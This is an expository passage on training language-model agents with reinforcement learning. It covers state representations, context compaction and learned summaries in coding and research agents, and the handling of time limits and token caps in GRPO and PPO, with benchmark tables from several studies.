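The experiment compared three kinds of policy trained with GRPO. The first received the starting board and its own past moves, the second received every past move and board, and the third received only the current board. During training, the puzzle software computed each new board. At test time, a separate model predicted each new board from the previous board and the latest move. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved.

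| Puzzle | Past moves only | All moves and boards | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Sudoku, harder | 69.2 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| Sokoban, harder | 0.0 | 30.2 | 31.6 |
| Futoshiki, harder | 0.0 | 16.9 | 42.6 |

On Sokoban, most of the gain came from supplying the boards, and deleting the history added another 19 points, even though the history contained nothing false. Yuan and Xie argue that redundant history makes the policy more likely to learn accidental patterns.

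The models in this experiment had to output each move without any reasoning. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because a model allowed to reason works out the future boards in its own text. An ordinary reasoning model can therefore build part of the state itself, so the near-zero scores of the policies that saw only moves don't show how well such a model would do.

Yuan and Xie also ran a test that separates the difficulty of finding good moves from the difficulty of generalizing. They replaced GRPO's estimated advantages with the true value of each move, computed by a puzzle-solving program. The moves-only policy then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles and the current-board policy 64.8%, so the gap shrank from 75 points to 10. A good state seems to help largely by making a sparse reward easier to learn from, although this test also skipped the supervised warm-up.

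The theory supports that reading. For a task of H steps, Yuan and Xie bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ H·ε(opt) + H·√C·ε(stat) + 2H³·ε(state)

Here ε(opt) is the optimization error, ε(stat) is the error in the estimated advantages, and ε(state) is the chance that the predictor gets a new state wrong. C measures how rarely the current policy visits the situations that the best policy would visit. C can grow exponentially with H if the policy is given only moves, because each sequence of moves then counts as a separate situation. If the policy is given states, all sequences that lead to the same board count as one situation, so C can stay small. The last term applies only to predicted states.

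That last term makes the bound weak on long tasks. The reward is at most 1 per step, so a bound larger than H guarantees nothing. On a 50-step task, the bound is informative only if the predictor is wrong less than once in 5,000 steps. The puzzle results are much better than this worst case implies.

### States without a simulator

Yuan and Xie stress that compressing a history doesn't make it a Markov state. Two summaries may describe the same position in different words, and the policy then has to learn that they are equivalent. A summary may also omit something that affects the future, and the usual training doesn't directly prevent this. In Sokoban, the summarizer would have to apply the rules of the game without error to turn a list of moves into a correct board.

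For tasks without puzzle software, they suggest several candidates for the state. In programming, it could be the current code plus the latest test output. In mathematics, it could be the set of results proved so far, and in revising a text, the latest draft. The programming state is easy to obtain because software can copy the files exactly. The current code can meet the formal definition of a state, since it is enough to determine what the next test will report, but it doesn't show which fixes the model has already tried and undone, so that work can be lost.

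Mathematics is harder because, without a formal proof checker, nothing certifies that a result has been proved. *Reasoning Cache* gives an example in which a summary carried an error forward. The problem describes two squares that share a corner and asks for the side of the second. The model placed one corner at the wrong coordinates, found only solutions in which the second square shrinks to a point, and guessed √2. With the corner in the right place, the answer is √3 − 1. The summary recorded the wrong coordinates, the false conclusion and the guess. In the next round, the model accepted the conclusion and derived the same coordinates again, so it might have done better with no summary at all.

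*Test-time Recursive Thinking* keeps a record of failures instead. In each round, the model writes several solutions, picks the one it judges best, and compares the others with it. It then adds what went wrong to a short list of things to avoid, such as a particular bug or a method that runs too slowly. This suits searches, where the model most needs to know what it has ruled out. The method involves no training. Because the model judges its own work, a mistaken entry on the list could steer it away from the right approach.

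On 203 hard programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 63.5% to 66.5% accuracy with the list and the strategies the model based on it. Letting the model write tests and run its programs on them raised accuracy to 73.9%. The larger gain came from running the code, which gave the model information its own text couldn't supply.

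## Agents trained to summarize their own history

A model solving a math problem writes everything in its context except the question. An agent's context fills much faster because every tool call adds text whose length the policy doesn't control. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trained an agent to answer research questions from a fixed collection of documents. Each search returns about 2,500 tokens of excerpts and each opened document up to 4,096 tokens, so eight documents can fill the agent's 32K context. An attempt may take 100 steps, but the agent is likely to fill its context long before then unless the software shortens the history.

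Compaction is in one way safer for an agent than for a math solver, because the agent can reread a file from disk if the summary leaves out its contents. But if the summary leaves out fixes the agent tried and undid, the agent has no other record of them.

### Compaction added only at deployment

Developers have mostly added compaction as a scaffold after training. *ReSum* (2025) brought it partly into training. GRPO trained the agent to continue from summaries written by a separate tool, but didn't train the tool.

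A model trained without compaction has not practiced writing summaries or continuing from them, and it has learned to finish within a single context. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how such training affects performance with compaction on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The smaller model tested was GLM-4.7-Flash, an open 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Before any reinforcement learning, compaction raised the model's score from 47.3% to 50.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning in a single 64K context, the model scored 52.5% without compaction and 48.2% with it.

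The larger GLM-4.5-Air didn't show this reversal. After ordinary reinforcement learning, compaction raised its score from 58.3% to 62.5%, so the extra room can outweigh the mismatch.

Summary quality affects performance even when the agent's other behavior is fixed. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent, summaries by Qwen3.5-27B raised the score from 50.5% to 55.5%, and summaries by the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered it to 49.0%.

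### One training episode with two compactions

Suppose an agent has to repair a date parser in a code repository. Under the procedure of Li, Hou and colleagues, the episode might run like this:

1. The agent reads files and runs tests until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context remain. The software adds an instruction to summarize, and the policy writes a summary.
2. The software clears the context and builds a new one from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns, copied word for word. The agent edits the parser until the context fills again, then writes a second summary, which also has to cover whatever still matters in the first.
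3. Starting from the second summary, the agent finishes the repair. The tests pass and the attempt earns a reward of 1.

The new context doesn't include the original request, so the agent has only the summary's restatement of its task. This splits the episode into five segments. The token counts are invented for illustration.

| Segment | Tokens the policy wrote | Tokens it wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
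| Reading and testing | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| First summary | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Editing | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Second summary | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Finishing the repair | 3,000 | 0 |

The update trains only on these 16,000 tokens. As with Delethink's chunks, each segment is a separate training sequence. Text that the policy only reads, such as tool outputs and the copied summary that opens the next context, doesn't count as an action.

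The final reward applies directly to the first summary, with no signal passed back through the later text. The summary's tokens are actions like any others, so the update makes them more likely when the attempt containing them succeeds.

### One advantage for every segment

The simplest way to assign credit is to give all five segments the same advantage. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond the Context Window* with SUPO, a version of GRPO for agents that summarize. Unlike Li, Hou and colleagues, they copy the original prompt into every new context. They presented the paper at the ACL conference, after an earlier version titled *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025).

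Even when all segments of an attempt share one advantage, its size depends on whether the mean reward is taken over attempts or over segments. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds in three segments, and the other three fail in one segment each. Averaged over attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the success gets an advantage of 1.73. Averaged over segments, the success counts three times, so the mean rises to 0.5 and its advantage falls to 1. Averaging over segments therefore gives long successes a smaller advantage, although they are the attempts from which the policy could learn to summarize. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the final score from 53% to 49% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, and from 47.7% to 42.1% on CodeGym, a set of puzzles that an agent solves by calling functions.

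The policy update also excludes attempts that run out of steps or summaries. Otherwise, a long attempt with good summaries but no answer would count as a failure, and the policy would learn to avoid summarizing. Without this exclusion, the BrowseComp-Plus score fell to 44%.

On BrowseComp-Plus, ordinary GRPO in one 64K context raised a 36-billion-parameter model's score from 28% to 39%. SUPO, which could use three such contexts, raised it from 31% to 53%. Adding summaries raised the untrained model's score by only 3 points, while training added 22 points with summaries and 11 without. The agent trained with summaries averaged 19.2 tool calls per question, compared with 6.7 for the agent trained without them. SUPO's lead comes partly from having three times as much total context.

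The comparison on CodeGym is fairer because each method had a total of 32K tokens. SUPO scored 47.7% with eight 4K contexts, and GRPO scored 44.5% with one 32K context, a difference of four problems out of 128. On SWE-bench Verified, SUPO could use ten 32K contexts, while GRPO had one. Lu and colleagues report that SUPO scored 55% with 74.9 tool calls per task, compared with 48% and 27.8 calls for GRPO. Allowing more summaries in testing than in training raised SUPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus further, to 60%.

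### Credit that depends on distance and content

When all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, good and bad summaries within that attempt get the same credit. Li, Hou and colleagues therefore use PPO, whose value model lets each token have its own advantage. PPO also needs only one attempt per task. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and compaction makes the attempts vary more in length.

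PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation. At each token it measures how much the value model's prediction V changed:

δ = reward + γ × V(next context) − V(current context)

The advantage of a token is then the sum of its own δ and all later ones, each multiplied by γλ once for every token of distance. Here γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how far credit reaches back. With compaction, the trainer handles each segment separately and puts the final reward at the end of each one. The first summary would then seem to lead directly to success, although in the example the policy wrote another 9,000 tokens first. The correction is

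advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage computed within the segment

where N is the number of tokens the policy wrote in later segments. Li, Hou and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length). If "length" means the 16,000 tokens of the whole attempt, the correction multiplies the first summary's advantages by 0.69 and the second summary's by 0.88.

Li, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is approximate. It shrinks an early segment's whole estimate, including changes in V within the segment, which the exact method would leave at full size. They accept the approximation because the exact calculation would have to pass values from each segment to the one before it, so the trainer couldn't process segments in parallel.

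Their other change is token-level normalization, which averages the loss over all the tokens in the batch so that each one has equal weight. If the loss were averaged within each segment first, the 1,000-token summary in the example would count as much as the 6,000 tokens of reading and testing, so each of its tokens would have six times the weight. An attempt with more compactions would also count more than one with fewer.

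Both changes mattered in tests on GLM-4.5-Air. Without the distance correction, its SWE-bench score fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. Without token-level normalization, it fell to 60.0%, about where the model had started. A version modeled on SUPO reached 61.8%, but it differs in several ways, so its lower score can't be attributed to the value model alone.

### How much of the gain comes from compaction in training

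Li, Hou and colleagues report that GLM-4.5-Air with CompactionRL scores 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks. These scores are 6.6 and 4.9 points higher than those of the same model with compaction added only at test time. The starting model had already learned to imitate attempts by the newer GLM-4.7. The SWE-bench figures come from 200 randomly chosen tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with published scores on the full benchmark.

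The experiment has enough versions to split up those gains. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Training | Compaction in testing | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No RL | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary RL | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
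| Ordinary RL | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with compaction, summaries not trained | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

For GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.7 points of the 6.6-point gain. Training the model to continue from summaries adds 2.0 points, and training it to write them adds 1.9. On Terminal-Bench, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 points of the 4.9-point gain, and using compaction during training accounts for the other 2.6. So roughly half of this model's total gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

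For GLM-4.7-Flash, all of the gain came from including compaction in training, because ordinary training made the model worse when compaction was on. On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from practice with compacted histories, whereas on Terminal-Bench, all of it came from training the summaries. This breakdown is uncertain because two points on SWE-bench is four tasks, and scores varied by up to 2.8 points between evaluation runs. Li, Hou and colleagues repeated the full method with two random seeds and saw similar results, but don't report repeats of the other versions.

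The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they were included in the loss, and shorter when they were left out. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from CompactionRL at 3.52 out of 5 and those from ordinary reinforcement learning at 3.30, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.42 for the difference. One bad summary listed an old database failure as the current test result, although a later run had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

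The obvious alternative to compaction is a longer context. GLM-4.5-Air trained without compaction in a 160K context reached 64.0% on SWE-bench when tested in the same context. CompactionRL did slightly better with an 80K context, though it could compact up to three times, for a total budget of 320K. The CompactionRL model fell to 61.8% when tested in a single 160K context, so training with compaction and deploying without it can also hurt performance. Z.AI has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, but the paper has no comparison at that size.

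### A direct signal for each summary

A final reward is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality, because success also depends on everything the agent did afterwards. Jiang and colleagues add a signal that is available before the task ends. They start from the principle that a good summary should let the agent act after compaction as it would have acted with the history still in view.

To measure this, the policy first continues from the compacted context as usual. The trainer then feeds the same continuation back to the model with the original history in front of it, and compares the two sets of token probabilities:

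distortion = Σ (over later action tokens) KL( π(· | compacted context) ‖ π(· | original history) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The sum runs until the next compaction or the end of the task. It affects training in two ways. Each summary receives the negative of its distortion as an extra reward, and each later action token receives its own advantage:

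log [ π(token | original history) / π(token | compacted context) ]

Suppose the summary doesn't mention that a slow test has already passed, and the agent reruns it. If the decisive token had a probability of 0.5 after compaction but would have had 0.05 with the full history, its advantage is −2.3, and the update makes it less likely. The summary is also penalized for causing the difference. The trainer multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

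This requires an extra scoring pass but no extra attempts. In that pass, the model reads the old history and the new continuation together, which can be nearly twice the agent's working limit, so it must be able to read more text than the agent ever sees at once.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in a 32K context with up to three compactions.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
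|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| GRPO plus the summary reward | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| GRPO plus the action signal | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| RECAP (both signals) | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| GRPO in a 128K context, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP gained 4.6 and 4.3 points over GRPO with compaction, and neither signal did as well alone. The gain on BrowseComp-Plus persisted at all four weights tested, from 0.03 to 1. The gain on SWE-bench was less consistent, with scores of 51.1%, 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8% at the four weights, two of which were no better than GRPO alone. The researchers picked the best weight on 100 separate problems, where it beat the runner-up by one.

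RECAP was most useful in short contexts. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy stayed between 60% and 63% in contexts from 16K to 64K tokens, while the model trained in a 128K context without compaction got considerably worse as its context shrank and it had to rely on summaries.

The method can miss omissions when an episode contains several compactions. Suppose the first summary omits a fact that becomes relevant only after the second. By then the "original history" used for comparison begins with the first summary, so it also lacks the fact, and the distortion is zero. Only the final reward can penalize the omission. The principle is also questionable when old text makes a model worse, as it did for the models that looped or lost their place in Cao and Xie's experiments. In those cases a summary that changed the agent's behavior would be an improvement. Keeping the task reward as the main objective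 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

*ECHO* (2026) carries over selected past turns instead of a free-form summary. At each compaction, the software keeps the last three turns and the policy selects up to eight earlier ones. Because each carried-over turn has an identifiable source, the trainer can direct extra credit to the turns that successful attempts reused. Selecting turns avoids false statements in a summary, but it can't combine many turns into one conclusion.

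### Letting the model edit its own context

In all these methods, the software controls when the context is cleared. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the policy choose when to clear it, as InftyThink+ does for reasoning on math problems. Its model, StateLM, has tools for searching a long text, reading a passage, writing notes and deleting any earlier message. In a typical cycle, the model searches, reads a passage, notes the important facts and deletes the passage. The notes remain, and a short stub replaces each deleted message.

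StateLM learned this mostly by imitation. Claude Opus 4.1 produced about 3,300 examples of the procedure, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer and deleted text promptly. They then trained the model with GRPO for 32 steps. The trainer saved a snapshot of the context at every edit and used a fixed number of snapshots per attempt, so that long attempts would not dominate the update. Each snapshot received the reward of the whole attempt.

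The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 14-billion-parameter version. The questions in NovelQA and ∞Bench are about long books, and those in LongMemEval are about long chat histories.

| Test | Ordinary Qwen3-14B | StateLM after imitation | StateLM after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | 77.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| ∞Bench | 75.0 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| LongMemEval | 54.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 5.5 | 51.3 | 52.7 |

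On the first three tests, StateLM used a 32K context and the ordinary model used 128K. The results are evidence that a model can learn to manage its context, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches this, because nearly all of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The large gap on BrowseComp-Plus overstates the value of deletion, because StateLM could search the source material, which averages 552K tokens, and the ordinary model had no search tools.

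Ordinary Qwen3 models didn't do well when given the tools and detailed instructions. The 14-billion-parameter model answered at most 30% of the book questions correctly, and it often failed because it didn't delete text before its context overflowed. Much larger models may not need the training. Qwen3-235B, with the same tools, a 256K context and no special training, scored 55.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the trained 14-billion-parameter model.

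Small models can also be too weak for the comparison to be informative. *ACM* (2026), a study of context management for agents, found in a case study of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that the benefit is measurable only when the policy can sustain long attempts at hard tasks. RECAP's gains with the newer Qwen3.5-4B suggest that whether a model is strong enough depends on more than its parameter count.

### Compaction in commercial coding agents

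Companies adopted compaction in training at about the same time, but they reported their own results, with fewer controls. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. It scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7% and 52.8% for its predecessor. These scores are weak evidence of compaction's effect, because the model also had a higher reasoning setting and an updated base model, and OpenAI published no version trained without compaction.

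The Composer models from Cursor, which makes a code editor, pause at a fixed context length, reason about what to keep, and write a summary. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries, much as SUPO does. Unlike SUPO, Cursor doesn't exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length. It saw no benefit from excluding them in small trials, and the summaries make such attempts rare.

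In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compare the summaries Composer is trained to write with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt. The tuned prompt is thousands of tokens long and produces summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt asks for little more than a summary of the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cursor claims that Composer's method halves the error caused by compaction while using one fifth of the tokens. The comparison uses CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, with compaction triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The result supports training a model to summarize over prompting it to, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better summaries and how much from the model making better use of them.

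In one example, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It summarized more than 100,000 tokens of its history in about 1,000, recording what it had built, which errors it had fixed and how. It also noted that the game still crashed before drawing a frame and suggested where to look next.

OpenAI has since moved away from relying on a single summary. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why a fix failed. The model has a context of about a million tokens, but long coding sessions can still fill it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can now keep notes across contexts. It can also recover details missing from the notes by searching earlier contexts, provided it realizes that it should look for them. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option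 and planned to make it the default within weeks.

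## Time limits and how an episode ends

Compaction lets an agent work past the end of its context, but every training episode still has to end, often at a limit reached before the task is over. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that how to handle a limit should depend on why it exists. If the limit is part of the task, as in an exam, the learner should see how much time remains. If the limit only serves training, for example by restarting a robot every few minutes to vary its practice, the learner should count the reward it could still have earned after the cutoff.

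### Limits that are part of the task

The smallest example in the paper has two states. The learner starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to stay in A and jump on the last step. If the state doesn't include the remaining time, it lacks the Markov property, and a policy can't learn this plan because it gets the same input at every step in A. The best such a policy can do in a ten-step episode is never jump.

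Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input, using ten random seeds. The extra input improved learning on several tasks. The difference was largest without discounting, where training without the time input often became unstable. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a policy given the remaining time in a 300-step episode learned to leap forward and fall just before time ran out. This maximizes distance within the limit but is useless for a robot that has to keep going.

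### Limits that only serve training

If a robot has to keep going past the time limit, training should not treat the cutoff as a real ending. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The value V of any state satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × V, so V is 100. If training treats the cutoff as an ending, the target for the last state is only 1, and the target for the state before it is 1.99. Bootstrapping fixes this by adding the discounted estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off. If that estimate is 100, the last target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the time limit were part of the task, the correct target for the last state would be 1.

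The wrong target also affects earlier states when the learner can't tell them from the last one. If all states look alike and an episode has T steps, one target in T omits the future, and one-step learning settles at

V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 1/T))

This gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 34 for episodes of 50.

In another example, the learner moves around a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and training episodes last at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of the same algorithm, and each learned a different policy:

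- The ordinary version heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.
- The version that sees the clock heads for a goal only if it can reach it, and otherwise stays still.
- The version that bootstraps at the cutoff heads for the goal worth 50 from everywhere.

Bootstrapping also worked on harder tasks. A Hopper agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the version with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the ordinary one.

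The correction matters less when episodes rarely reach the limit, and it depends on a good estimate of value at the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that the learner has experience of the situations it must evaluate.

Gym, then the most common library of environments, made the mistake easy. It wrapped its tasks in a time limit by default and reported a timeout as an ordinary ending, so Pardo and colleagues had to remove the wrapper and modify PPO. In 2022, version 0.26 of Gym replaced the single "done" signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and its successor Gymnasium kept them. The learning algorithm still has to treat the two differently, as Reda and colleagues did when they stopped counting the 1,000-step limit as an ending.

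### Thinking budgets as time limits

Pardo and colleagues didn't study language models, so applying their distinction to thinking budgets is an inference. An unfinished answer usually scores 0, which makes the budget part of the training task even if the developer chose it only to save money. The model's input should then include the number of tokens remaining, but the prompt usually doesn't state the limit and no countdown is provided.

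The length of its text gives the model an indirect measure of elapsed time, which Pardo and colleagues note is enough if the limit never changes. A model trained with one fixed cap can therefore learn roughly when to finish. But if a user later allows eight times as many tokens, nothing in the model's input indicates the change.

If the deployed model will have more tokens than it had in training, the cap exists only for training, and a cut-off answer should get credit for the reward it might have earned with more tokens. An answer cut off one line before the correct remainder might deserve 0.95 instead of 0. GRPO has no value model to estimate that reward, but for the same reason it avoids the error that sent the ordinary grid learner toward goals it couldn't reach. GRPO still can't teach a policy good timing if the policy can't tell how much time is left.

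### Ignoring or penalizing cut-off answers

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes the low score for a cut-off answer as noise, since sound reasoning can receive it merely for being long. The recipe has two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off answers out of the loss. Soft overlong punishment introduces the penalty gradually, so that an answer of L tokens has its reward changed by

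- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- −(L − 16,384) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and the cap of 20,480

Before any length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 to the penalty, so it earns 0.5. The policy can learn from answers that finish late as well as from those that hit the cap.

Plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30% on the 2024 AIME, and filtering raised that to 36%. The gradual penalty, added later, raised the score from 38% to 41%. Because the changes were cumulative, the size of each gain may depend on the order in which they were added.

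Filtering seems to help most when the cap is tight. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it improved training at 8K tokens, helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and hurt at 32K. *VL Norm* (2025) found neither filtering nor the gradual penalty effective for a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because overlong answers were no longer penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest answers and limited exploration.

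With PPO, filtering can also change what the policy is trying to achieve. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, analyze a simplified case in which the whole answer is a single action. Let p be the chance that an answer finishes, μ the average reward of finished answers, and V the value model's prediction for the question. If the policy learns only from finished answers, its expected update works out to

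∇μ + (μ − V) ∇log p

where ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that most increases a quantity. The first term improves finished answers, and the second makes finishing more likely. If the value model also learns only from finished answers, V approaches μ and the second term disappears. A policy that finishes 20% of its answers and gets 80% of those right then seems better than one that finishes 90% and gets half of those right, although the first solves 16% of problems and the second 45%.

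Zhou and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens and removed cut-off answers from both networks' updates. The average reward of finished answers rose, but eventually nearly every answer hit the limit. With no filtering, the reward repeatedly collapsed. The best of the three options was to remove cut-off answers from the policy's updates but not the value model's, which keeps V below μ. That run still had a sudden drop near step 160, so they made two further changes to how the value model learns.

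GRPO uses the group mean in place of V. The same reasoning suggests that it matters whether cut-off answers still count toward that mean when the policy doesn't train on them. Implementations of "overlong filtering" that differ on this point could get different results.

### Hard truncation with a different normalization

A developer may also set a short cap on purpose, to get concise answers. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give 0 to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They argue that earlier attempts to do this lost accuracy because of the optimizer, not the length rule. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored 0 on nearly half of their questions, mostly because of the cap, so the model learned nothing from those questions under GRPO. On other questions, one answer might look exceptional only because the cap had cut off the rest.

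DLER still subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 16 answers to each of two questions, with one correct answer to the first question and eight to the second.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Advantage of a correct answer, DLER's normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 | 2.39 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

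The lone success still counts for more, but by less than a factor of two instead of nearly four. When Liu and colleagues trained R1-Distill 7B with GRPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling. With the new normalization, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points above GRPO, with answers of similar length. The full recipe also allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens such as "Wait" and replaces questions on which every answer gets the same score.

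| Model | AIME 2024, % correct | Average tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.8 | 16,916 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B with DLER | 34.4 | 3,551 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 55.4 | 13,241 |
| R1-Distill 7B with DLER | 55.6 | 3,230 |

Liu and colleagues added more elaborate length penalties to the same recipe and didn't improve on this result. The penalties gave the same tradeoff between accuracy and length. Truncation also reduces the compute needed for training, because generation stops at the cap.

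These scores show that a short cap need not reduce accuracy below that of the starting model, but it may still lead to lower accuracy than a longer cap would. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who assembled the DeepScaleR problem set, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems with caps of up to 24K tokens and reached 43.1% on the same exam. The two projects differ in other ways, but the gap of nearly nine points suggests that the longer answers helped.

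### What a fixed cap costs at larger budgets

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback directly in *Budget Internalization*, the newest comparison of these remedies. They trained three small models with fixed token caps and tested them at budgets far above those caps. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a 4K cap, scored 34.8 points above the untrained model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME when both had 4K tokens, but 30.2 points below it when both had 64K. At 64K, its answers averaged about 5K tokens, while the untrained model's averaged 27K. All 18 main training runs, across three model families, showed the same reversal.

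The researchers then changed one part of training at a time using Qwen3.5-4B and a cap of 8K. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

| Training | Tested at 8K | Tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Cut-off answers score 0 | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Cut-off answers left out of the loss | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Gradual penalty, as in DAPO | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Model forced to answer at the cap, then scored | 7.0 | 77.2 |
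| Cut-off answers score 0, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |

No method kept both the gain at 8K and the original accuracy at 64K. Each row comes from one training run, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points, so the ranking of the three middle methods at 64K is uncertain. However, the loss relative to the untrained model is much too large to be explained by this noise.

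The result for filtering conflicts with a claim on the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* that filtering let a programming model use 64K tokens after training with 32K. The cap in that training was four times as long, so it probably cut off fewer answers.

Forcing an answer comes closest to rewarding partial reasoning for its own value. When a response reached the cap, the software closed the reasoning and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to state a result. This preserved long reasoning but gave the model little incentive to finish on its own. The test at 8K gave no credit for unfinished answers, a disadvantage the model hadn't faced in training.

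The cause isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on two sets of its own correct answers, both with about 4K tokens of reasoning at most. It scored 83.0% at 64K after training on answers that had ended naturally, but 40.4% after training on longer answers that software had cut off at 4,096 tokens and then forced to a conclusion. The damage came from teaching the model to conclude where the software had interrupted it, not from the shortness of the examples.

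Forcing the trained model to continue didn't restore the lost accuracy. With up to four rounds of this budget forcing, the 4K-trained model wrote about 2,600 more tokens on the AIME but was no more accurate at 64K. The Delethink model did keep improving past its training budget, possibly because its input never showed how many chunks it had used.

For some tasks, shorter reasoning is worthwhile because it saves many tokens and lowers scores only slightly. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the 8K-trained model scored 2.2 points below the untrained one at 64K while using 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, it lost 1.0 point and used 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320.

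### Raising the budget in stages

Another approach is to start with a short cap and raise it later, so that early training uses less compute and the policy eventually practices long reasoning. Luo and colleagues began at 8K tokens, moved to 16K at step 1,040 and to 24K at step 1,520. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* reports AIME accuracy of 33%, 38% and 43% at the three stages. The run took 3,800 A100 hours, while Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's procedure with the same small model would take at least 70,000. But that estimate assumes about 8,000 steps at 32K tokens or more, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute was saved by raising the cap in stages.

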